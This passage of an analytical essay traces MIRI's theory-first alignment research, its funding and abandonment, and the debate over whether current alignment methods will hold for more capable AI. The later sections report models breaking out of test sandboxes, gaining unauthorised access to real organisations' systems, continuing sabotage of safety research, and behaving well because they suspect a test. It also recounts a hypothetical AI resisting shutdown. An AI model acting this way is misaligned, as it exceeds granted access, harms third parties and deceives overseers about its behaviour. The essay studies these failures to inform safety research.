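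The training would not have to be perfect. Christiano compared the target to a huge crater, with the right behaviour somewhere inside and plenty of good-enough behaviour around it. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. If it also asks what they want and doesn't manipulate them, they can correct its other mistakes. Dewey thought there was about a 75 percent chance that other research, and this kind in particular, was more promising than HRAD. He said he would be very surprised if nobody could apply this kind of research to early advanced AI.

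Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough for people to write as code, which made them easier to attack. Dewey thought Dai had a point, but said he had found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand than MIRI's.

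Soares did not think AIXI was a fair test of basic theory. It combined ideas that the field already used, such as searching through possible moves and preferring simple explanations, and added little for someone who knew them. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian probability to justify and analyse their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. This aim is more modest and more plausible than a complete description of an AI. It also weakens the claim that the theory has to come first, since people can build a system and then use such a theory to analyse it.

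A commenter offered Dewey a closer precedent, from programs that run several processes at once. These programs easily fail when two processes change the same data or wait for each other forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements exactly, for example that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it, and then to check the design. The logic is useful even though it covers only one part of the program. Dewey found the comparison interesting. But unlike a program that an engineer writes, a trained network has no written design to check or change.

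Dewey gave HRAD work only a 10 percent chance of a large benefit, but he still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of it, because even that chance was valuable and few other funders or researchers would take it up. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this work.

### The larger grant

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the previous grant and not far below the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

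The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation who was also interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

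Lewis had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and the winner sent the money to MIRI.

The new review improved Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's ability. It also covered logical induction, which none of the outside academics had reviewed in 2016. It did not settle whether the theory would apply to the AI that gets built. On balance, the advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now felt surer that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for such a chance even if it expects the research to produce nothing useful.

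### How the forecasts look in 2026

So far, the advisers have been right about the kind of AI to expect, though the 20 years they had in mind run until 2036. The most capable systems are trained networks, and people find out how reliable they are mainly by testing them. The advisers thought HRAD was least likely to help in this scenario. Much of Dewey's 25 percent rested on the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. That has become much less likely, so by his own reasoning the figure should now be lower.

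Soares was right that advanced AI would not be based on logic and that by default its developers would not understand how it reasons. He hoped basic research could give them that understanding, but it has not. In 2015 he set MIRI what he called a very ambitious goal, "a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020", which it did not reach. He meant a theory as general as AIXI, but of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

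Developers adopted the part of Dewey's alternative that makes an AI useful more fully than the part that was supposed to make it safe. Learning from human judgments did apply to advanced AI, and developers now use it routinely. But Dewey's argument for its safety depended on people endorsing the steps of an AI's reasoning. The raters who trained InstructGPT compared finished answers, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

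No developer is publicly known to have used an HRAD result to design, diagnose or repair a deployed AI system. This counts heavily against precise specification, which depended on developers adopting a new kind of design. It is weaker evidence against deconfusion, because clearer concepts can influence researchers without visibly changing a product. Nobody has a theory that would make prediction possible. Incidental utility is the easiest of the four claims to defend. Rice and Manheim cite Dai's view that decision theory can help people understand failures that come from flawed ways of making decisions, which could be true even if nobody uses decision theory to build an AI.

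The review also left out MIRI's machine-learning agenda, because in 2016 MIRI had done too little on it for Open Philanthropy to assess. This was the part of MIRI's work that best fitted how AI later developed, since it assumed that AI might arrive soon and be no more principled than deep learning.

ARC's work on mechanistic estimates is perhaps the current research most similar to HRAD. Like a logical inductor, ARC's estimator has to give a numerical estimate of a computation's result without running the whole computation. But ARC works from the details of a particular network, whereas HRAD aimed to describe ideal reasoning in general.

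## What the theory-first programme did after 2016

MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda in May 2016, six months before Christiano's essay. Jessica Taylor, who led the work, listed its three assumptions in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*: advanced AI would probably look like a more powerful version of existing machine learning, it might arrive within a couple of decades, and developers should first build systems for specific tasks such as curing cancer. Taylor was not confident in all three but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

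### Three problems from the machine-learning agenda

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes eight research areas and sets a severe standard for all of them. A solution has to keep working on systems far more capable than today's, so it can't depend on the AI failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. One guarantee they had in mind was that the system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

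One of the eight areas was informed oversight. Suppose an AI writes stories and a person rewards the good ones. The AI might plagiarise, which is easier to do than to detect, or hide a coded message that takes far longer to find than to insert. Taylor wanted to train the AI to accompany each story with a report that would help the person judge it. Christiano named this problem. ARC's later puzzle about a truthful reporter and a diamond is closely related.

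Another area, conservative concepts, dealt with strange cases that technically satisfy a goal, such as a poisonous sandwich when the goal is to make a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues wanted systems to learn concepts that leave out highly unusual examples, even if that meant rejecting some good sandwiches.

They gave the most detail on inductive ambiguity identification, which means noticing when the training examples don't settle the answer. They illustrated it with a parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The training photos showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask how to classify one.

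One approach, "Knows What It Knows" learning, can do this in simple cases. Suppose there are 100 candidate rules for labelling tanks, one of them is correct, and a person always labels correctly when asked. The system answers only if all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it asks, and the person's label eliminates at least one rule. The system therefore never makes a mistake and asks at most 99 questions. Taylor described a harder version with uncertain labels. A learner can also succeed at this version with high probability if the set of rules is small or simple enough.

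The method fails if the correct rule isn't on the list. Taylor thought it usually wouldn't be, since a full description of the universe won't fit inside an AI that is part of it. So Taylor tried a weaker assumption:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f

Here Q(f) is the probability the AI initially gives to a rule f, and P(f) is the probability it should give. If k is 1,000 and a rule deserves 50 percent, the AI must give it at least 0.05 percent. The AI can therefore start out badly wrong, but it can't rule out the truth. Early results suggested that an AI meeting this condition could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour, at least in some settings.

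Taylor and colleagues considered this the same technical challenge as the distributional shift problem described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But they thought a method that was right about 95 percent of the time was useless where a single error could be disastrous.

The agenda didn't last long. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI had reduced its focus on these problems because they had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other work, though it still thought them highly important. The researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

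MIRI's scores for its own public research show a similar pattern. The scale runs from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), and each area's score depends mostly on its largest technical result.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection, later part of "robust delegation" | 3 | 4 | 4 |
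| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | not scored separately |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | not scored separately |

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), most of the machine-learning agenda belonged in the last two rows. MIRI was making more progress on how an ideal agent should reason than on how to give an AI the right goal or limit the damage from a wrong one. It had also done less work on the last two problems, so the scores don't show which problems were harder.

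### A private search for a different kind of AI

By 2017 MIRI's senior staff thought AGI might come sooner than they had expected. One reason was AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players without a large conceptual advance. MIRI decided to explore new lines of research and keep them private at first.

MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) describes the new work in general terms. MIRI's researchers were looking for new foundations for optimisation, the search for good solutions, that people could understand and direct from the start. They hoped these would apply as broadly as gradient descent. They were also trying to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent, and running experiments on some specific alignment problems. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. MIRI also began recruiting engineers as well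 as mathematicians.

MIRI had therefore taken up experimental work, but not on existing AI systems. It thought that even major progress in making current systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

The aim was still deconfusion, or clearer concepts. Soares used infinity as an example. If 8 plus infinity is infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 equal to 0. This confused even the best mathematicians of 1700, but a modern student can learn the concepts that resolve it. Soares thought people were still similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a goal.

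MIRI also adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. MIRI worried that a good theory of how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory helped people invent modern machine learning, so publishing something like it might speed up AI. Nobody could tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find.

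MIRI also had practical reasons not to publish. Researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to consider the danger of publishing each idea. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that many would benefit from half-formed thoughts. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

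MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what they were funding. It was nevertheless optimistic in 2018. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack all the basic alignment problems.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work stopped partly because it was going too slowly to be ready before AGI. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project or looked for something new. Soares and many others still had some hope in the theory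 behind the project.

A lack of money doesn't explain the failure. MIRI's spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, and it had enough support that winter to skip its usual fundraiser. Even after the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and didn't expect their next project to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

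Not all of MIRI's staff worked only on theory-first research. Hubinger was working there in 2020 when he wrote his overview of 11 proposals for safe advanced AI, which covered the leading ideas in prosaic alignment.

### From research to a call for a halt

After 2020 MIRI scaled back its alignment research and looked for a better plan, but didn't find one it believed in. In early 2024 it announced that public communication and policy would come before research. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, said this was because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. The success of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss human extinction.

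In *Malo Bourgon statement*, written for a US Senate forum in December 2023, Bourgon said that MIRI still hoped a large research effort would eventually solve alignment, though this might take generations. He was about to present a new strategy as MIRI's chief executive. But Soares and Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

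One member of staff dissented in a footnote to the new strategy, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that it should do more experimental work, partly to support regulation. But the leadership now aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, according to MIRI's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024).

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised its work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's sponsors, no longer expected this kind of research to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then Demski had been out of a job for over a month, and had spent much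 of the first half of the year on the decision process, grant applications and job hunting.

The decision puzzled some supporters. In the discussion under MIRI's announcement, one pointed out that a halt is useful because it gives people time to do something, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support research on the problems it thought people would have to solve in that time. A MIRI employee replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. So a lack of time was only part of the explanation. Another commenter at first opposed the move but came to think the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

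MIRI now does little technical alignment research. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* introduced AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on AI. MIRI's staff also write articles, appear in the media and meet policymakers. Its main research group studies governance and had six papers accepted for a workshop that summer. In a representative paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current AI.

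### Theory outside MIRI

Others have continued the theoretical work. Small groups such as Orthogonal and Dovetail took up agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI for years, probably has the most developed programme. Kosoy uses learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can achieve with a given amount of experience, to study the kind of agent that interested MIRI.

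Kosoy's work addresses the problem that limited Taylor's. A standard Bayesian reasoner has a list of complete descriptions of the world and learns which fits best, so it has few guarantees if the true description isn't on the list. In 2017 Kosoy built on logical induction to handle incomplete descriptions, and MIRI noted that the methods also worked for ordinary prediction problems unrelated to logic. By 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed a broader framework, infra-Bayesianism.

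An urn shows the basic idea. It contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins a prize if it guesses correctly:

bet on red: wins with probability 1/3
bet on black: wins with probability between 0 and 2/3
bet on "not red": wins with probability 2/3

A Bayesian would assign a probability to each possible mixture of black and yellow, but an infra-Bayesian agent can leave the mixture open and judge each bet by its worst case. Because it knows the share of red but not how the rest divides between black and yellow, it prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "not red" to either.

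In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved results about how well an agent can learn under this kind of uncertainty. In their setting, each model gives a set of possible probability distributions for every decision, and an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far can choose any distribution from the set. They measured the learner's regret, which is how far it falls short of what it could have secured if it had known the right model from the start. If the total regret after T rounds is √T, the average per round is:

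√T / T = 1/√T

That is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000, so the disadvantage of not knowing the model gradually disappears. Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret that differ but are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn at a rate of this general kind.

The result is closer to mainstream machine learning than most of MIRI's early papers, because it covers versions of standard problems in reinforcement learning. Researchers outside AI safety can compare it with their own results. But Appel and Kosoy didn't address how much computation the learner would need, and efficiency is also an unsolved problem for logical induction. Nobody can yet use the result to check or train a large neural network.

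Few people do this work. In mid-2024 ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that had supported it, reported a new infra-Bayesian account of quantum physics and work by trainee researchers on how infra-Bayesian agents might bargain. ALTER was also excited about a new source of British government funding for mathematical approaches to AI.

### The wrong approach, or too little time?

MIRI mostly blames a lack of time. On its website, it says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that progress was slow at MIRI and in the rest of the field. This fits Bourgon's guess that alignment might take generations. Mathematicians took far more than a few years to stop being confused about infinity, and if alignment is similarly slow, a few years of work by a small institute would be little evidence of whether the approach can succeed.

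Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that Yudkowsky developed his ideas with hand-coded AI in mind, and that he and Soares now discuss neural networks but "come to the exact same conclusions they always have". She thought today's AI might be less dangerous than they suppose because it is trained on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. A MIRI employee answered that the type of AI was never central to the argument, because any sufficiently powerful system would be hard to align, and one that nobody designed by hand would be harder.

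This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warnings but a weaker defence of its research. Even if every kind of powerful AI is dangerous, the kind people build still affects which research will help. MIRI spent its largest budgets looking for an alternative to gradient descent while the rest of the field was showing how much gradient descent could achieve.

The machine-learning agenda ended too early to show much about its problems, though other researchers went on to study several of them. Agent foundations produced mathematics that people are still extending, and the MIRI employee who answered Collier considers it a clear success because its ideas shaped how people talk about agents. But after more than a decade, agent foundations has not produced a method for aligning a trained network, which is harder to explain by a lack of time alone.

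The private research is the hardest to judge. Soares himself couldn't say whether the theory or the execution was at fault, and outsiders have much less information. Secrecy may have kept dangerous ideas from spreading, but it also left few people able to tell MIRI in 2018 that its optimism was misplaced, and it makes the failure hard for others to learn from.

MIRI's record makes it less likely that anyone will meet its standard soon. Its researchers believed in the standard, chose their own problems and had several years of good funding, but they still gave up on their most ambitious attempt. That is a reason to doubt plans that depend on having such a theory first, but much weaker evidence that AI is safe without one. MIRI's leaders concluded instead that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

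## Do methods that work now hold for more capable systems?

MIRI's call for a halt depends on its leaders' prediction that today's methods for making AI behave acceptably will stop working, with little warning, once AI is capable enough to be dangerous. Soares and Yudkowsky each made this case in 2022, and Christiano replied to Yudkowsky.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares guesses that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. It would not need training in its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same moment.

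The argument rests on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training teach an AI the same ways of reasoning accurately, because those ways work everywhere. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes this as reality "hitting back". Nothing comparable corrects a goal, because two AIs can have equally accurate pictures of the world and still have different goals. If both do what developers reward in every training case, training does not favor either one.

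Soares adds to MIRI's usual example of evolution and birth control by arguing that becoming smarter improved people's beliefs without changing their desires. Clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they are not eager to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about how many descendants each meal will bring, even though they could now do the calculations.

He illustrates the danger with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations. There the AI learns to pursue goals described in English, let designated characters remove it from a game, and give good answers to moral questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly, and its training to accept being shut down stops working, because an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on.

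Soares thinks an AI could rewrite its own code, but his argument doesn't depend on this, since humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains. His argument is weaker for having only one example of the process, human evolution. Evolution also had no foresight, while developers can anticipate trouble and change the training. He acknowledges this objection but doesn't answer it in the essay. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines the AI having, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

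### The first critical try

Yudkowsky also argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time someone runs an AI intelligent enough for misalignment to be fatal. People can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but this failure would kill everyone who could learn from it.

He doesn't think the problem is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also isn't asking for proof, and would accept an AI that did something decisive for the world's safety with less than a 50 percent chance of killing a billion people.

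Yudkowsky doubts that ordinary training can align a superintelligence. Developers can't run a lethal AI, see whether it kills its operators and correct it afterwards. They have to train in safe conditions and hope the result carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear in safe conditions. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If that problem appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems leading to superintelligence, the second half will first arise after AI has started hiding things from its developers.

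### What Christiano accepted and what he didn't

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that there will be a first critical try, but rejected the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before then. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the two ideas. He argued that researchers already had small models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they couldn't yet meet, and could make progress on both.

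He also argued that nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI required developers to train a system at a low level of intelligence and then suddenly run it at a high one. They could keep training it as it gradually became more capable. He thought evolution was a poor analogy for this and suggested animal breeding instead. If people had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought they would probably have both traits across the present range of human ability. He allowed that the approach might eventually break down, but perhaps only far beyond that range if the smartest friendly people carefully ran the breeding.

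On deception, he answered that researchers can study it in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the problems that come later, and if they fail, those problems hardly matter because everyone will already be dead. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's arithmetic, but it assumes that people could tell whether they had solved deception. Yudkowsky denies this. He says developers can only train and observe outward behaviour, and have no general way to put a particular property inside a system or check that it is there.

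Alongside his list of 27 disagreements, Christiano agreed that a very wide range of motives could lead a capable AI to behave well in training, since doing so would preserve its influence. He also agreed that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the problem much worse for institutions but not much worse for science. That distinction matters less if those institutions also do the science, under pressure to release the next model.

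### Better behaviour in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's recent tests are some of the best evidence for the empirical camp. Developers often run an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. In these tests, Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox and leaves something useful outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, did so in 3.1 percent.

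Two weeks later, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) described a test of this kind in more detail in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Yang (2026) describes the set-up in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a routine maintenance task, sometimes with a note of urgency. The instructions neither tell the model to leave the sandbox nor permit it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one so that nothing real is at risk.

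Siren distinguishes reaching outside from using outside resources without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 used them without such authorisation in 25.8 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6 to 1.6 percent, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent.

As Christiano's picture predicts, a capable model behaved badly, its developer noticed, and its successors behaved better while also becoming more capable. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68 to 96 percent when the system prompt described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to come from carelessness about unstated limits, which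 is easier to fix than a determination to escape.

It is less clear why the newer models improved. According to Yang, Anthropic suspects that training on examples of respecting boundaries helped, but isn't certain. Anthropic also cautions that Siren's percentages are not probabilities of misbehaviour in normal use. O'Rahilly and Kaviani say that Anthropic now runs Siren before each release to help decide what to address. That is sensible, but the more a developer fixes what one test finds, the weaker a good score on that test becomes as evidence about anything else.

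Alignment doesn't automatically improve with newer models either. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Methods that had been good enough for earlier models did not produce an acceptable new one, although OpenAI discovered this through testing before release.

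The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has mixed results too. In one round of tests, AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. It also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did so 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. These rates show no steady trend.

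### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

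Other companies' models had done similar things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is reassuring evidence that such incidents are rare, though Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the scan.

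AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with internet access, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and in one of the other models' 79 runs combined.

These incidents aren't a sharp left turn, because people noticed them, sometimes late, and could respond. But they undermine any claim that present methods work well and that the only question is whether they will keep working. The incidents also came from models trying too hard at an assigned task, which is closer to Christiano's worry about reward-seeking AI than to the picture of an AI with a secret long-term plan.

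### Why passing a test isn't enough

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good results hard to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested.

Call such a model an actor. After a test in which the model behaves well, the odds that it is aligned change like this:

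new odds = old odds × P(behaves well | aligned) / P(behaves well | actor)

Suppose an aligned model always behaves well, while an actor, a misaligned model pretending to be aligned, behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If the actor recognises every test, both models are certain to produce good results, so no number of good results changes the odds that a model is aligned. If the actor misses 4 tests in 100 and misbehaves in those, each good result multiplies the odds by 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A hundred good results in a row would multiply them by about 59 if the actor's lapses are independent. But the lapses may not be independent. If the actor fails to recognise only one kind of test, and the developers rarely run that kind, they will learn much less.

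Real models don't have perfect scores, which makes an actor even harder to identify. An actor that misbehaves only in the 4 percent of tests it doesn't recognise would fail 4 percent of them, but so might a well-meaning model that is sometimes careless. None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 is an actor. AISI's 96 percent and Anthropic's sandbox results come from different tests, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it is, or changing its behaviour as a result.

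Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given Claude access to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions would have had less reason to hold back. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's researchers as unsure how far the agent in their incident "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

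Developers therefore need to know how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, as well as how common the suspicion is. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

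XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. The sandbox results offer a small hint in favour of training. A model that behaved well only because it was being tested would have had reason not to look outside the sandbox, but the newer models still did so in about a quarter of scenarios and then mostly didn't misuse what they found. But a model might not have thought the testers would mind it looking outside.

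In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), an outside commentator, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 remained low. This judgment covers one model at its current level of ability, and it could be right even if the methods behind that model later fail for more capable systems.

### A 20 to 30 percent chance of breakdown

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guesses that existing methods for alignment and control have a 20 to 30 percent chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman.

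He divides most current research into work on how training shapes behaviour, work on preventing harm from a model that misbehaves, and work on detecting misalignment. He thinks the approaches within each of the first two groups are strongly correlated, so a whole group might fail at once. If very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards regardless of how developers set up the details, every attempt to adjust those details fails. Monitoring fails once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Detection might still work, but developers could have no good response to what they find. ARC's attempt to explain networks without sampling them is meant as a backup for that case.

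A commenter objected that the estimate made no sense, because Christiano had written in the same post that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. The commenter asked how there could be a 70 to 80 percent chance that the methods will work all the way to superhuman models if they don't work on today's.

Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that the methods "cannot be used to get competitive work out of an AI system" without a takeover. Today's AI misbehaves but won't take over, and he thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes his estimate less comforting than it sounds, because he is judging only whether the methods could prevent a takeover if people used them well. He thinks it fairly likely that they could and that an AI takeover happens anyway because people don't implement them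 well enough.

Another reader pointed out that this seemed hard to square with his overall estimate of the chance of a takeover, which is also about 20 to 30 percent. Christiano answered that people might avoid a takeover even if existing methods fail, by finding new ones or agreeing not to build AI they can't control. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Let the chance of breakdown be 25 percent, and suppose that half of those cases end in a takeover:

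0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

The other 75 percent of cases, where the methods could have worked, must contribute another 12.5 points for the total to reach 25 percent, so a takeover must occur in one in six of them.

The first commenter said that Christiano's definition of "break down" cleared up most of the confusion, but argued that most of what passes for alignment work is more reinforcement learning in environments vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that today's models act much as one would expect if nobody had tried to align them. As evidence, the commenter claimed that the recent security incidents had happened at roughly similar rates in all models, despite large differences in how much developers invested in alignment.

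AISI's figures don't fit that claim well. In its challenge, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five and the other models in about one in eighty. Siren found a large difference between Mythos 5 and its successors from the same company. These results suggest that something developers do matters. The commenter's point about what the evidence covers is stronger, because adjusting the training until a model stops doing what a test detects can improve behaviour a great deal without anyone knowing what the model has learned. Christiano counts such adjustments among existing methods and gives them a better chance than the commenter does, who considers the case very weak but not impossible.

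### Evidence that could change minds

In 2022 Soares predicted that AI would do better on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. Better test scores alone therefore shouldn't change his mind. Christiano also expected progress from trial and error, so the fall in sandbox misuse is at most weak evidence for one view over the other.

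Soares admitted that most of the early warning he expected had already arrived, so sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the model of a sharp left turn, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without one. He could not specify those thresholds and said only that he hoped to know them when he saw them. An AI that solves open problems in physics and still mostly does as it is told seems like a candidate, but nobody else can say whether it counts unless the threshold is fixed beforehand.

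Christiano's view is easier to test. If capable models learned to game their training however developers varied it, he would have to raise his estimate of the chance that current methods will break down. If modest changes to training reliably prevented this, he could lower it. Researchers could also give a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test. If Mythos 5.2 behaved equally well when it had good reason to think its actions were real, the improvement since Mythos 5 would be much stronger evidence for the empirical camp. If misuse returned to near the old rate, the theorists would have a clear example of training that had taught a model to behave well only when it suspected a test.

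Yudkowsky would probably accept such results within their limits. He wrote that producing dangerous behaviour early to study it helps if researchers can do three things, which he thought sounded "possibly kinda hard": foresee all the later problems, create them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

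## How funding moved

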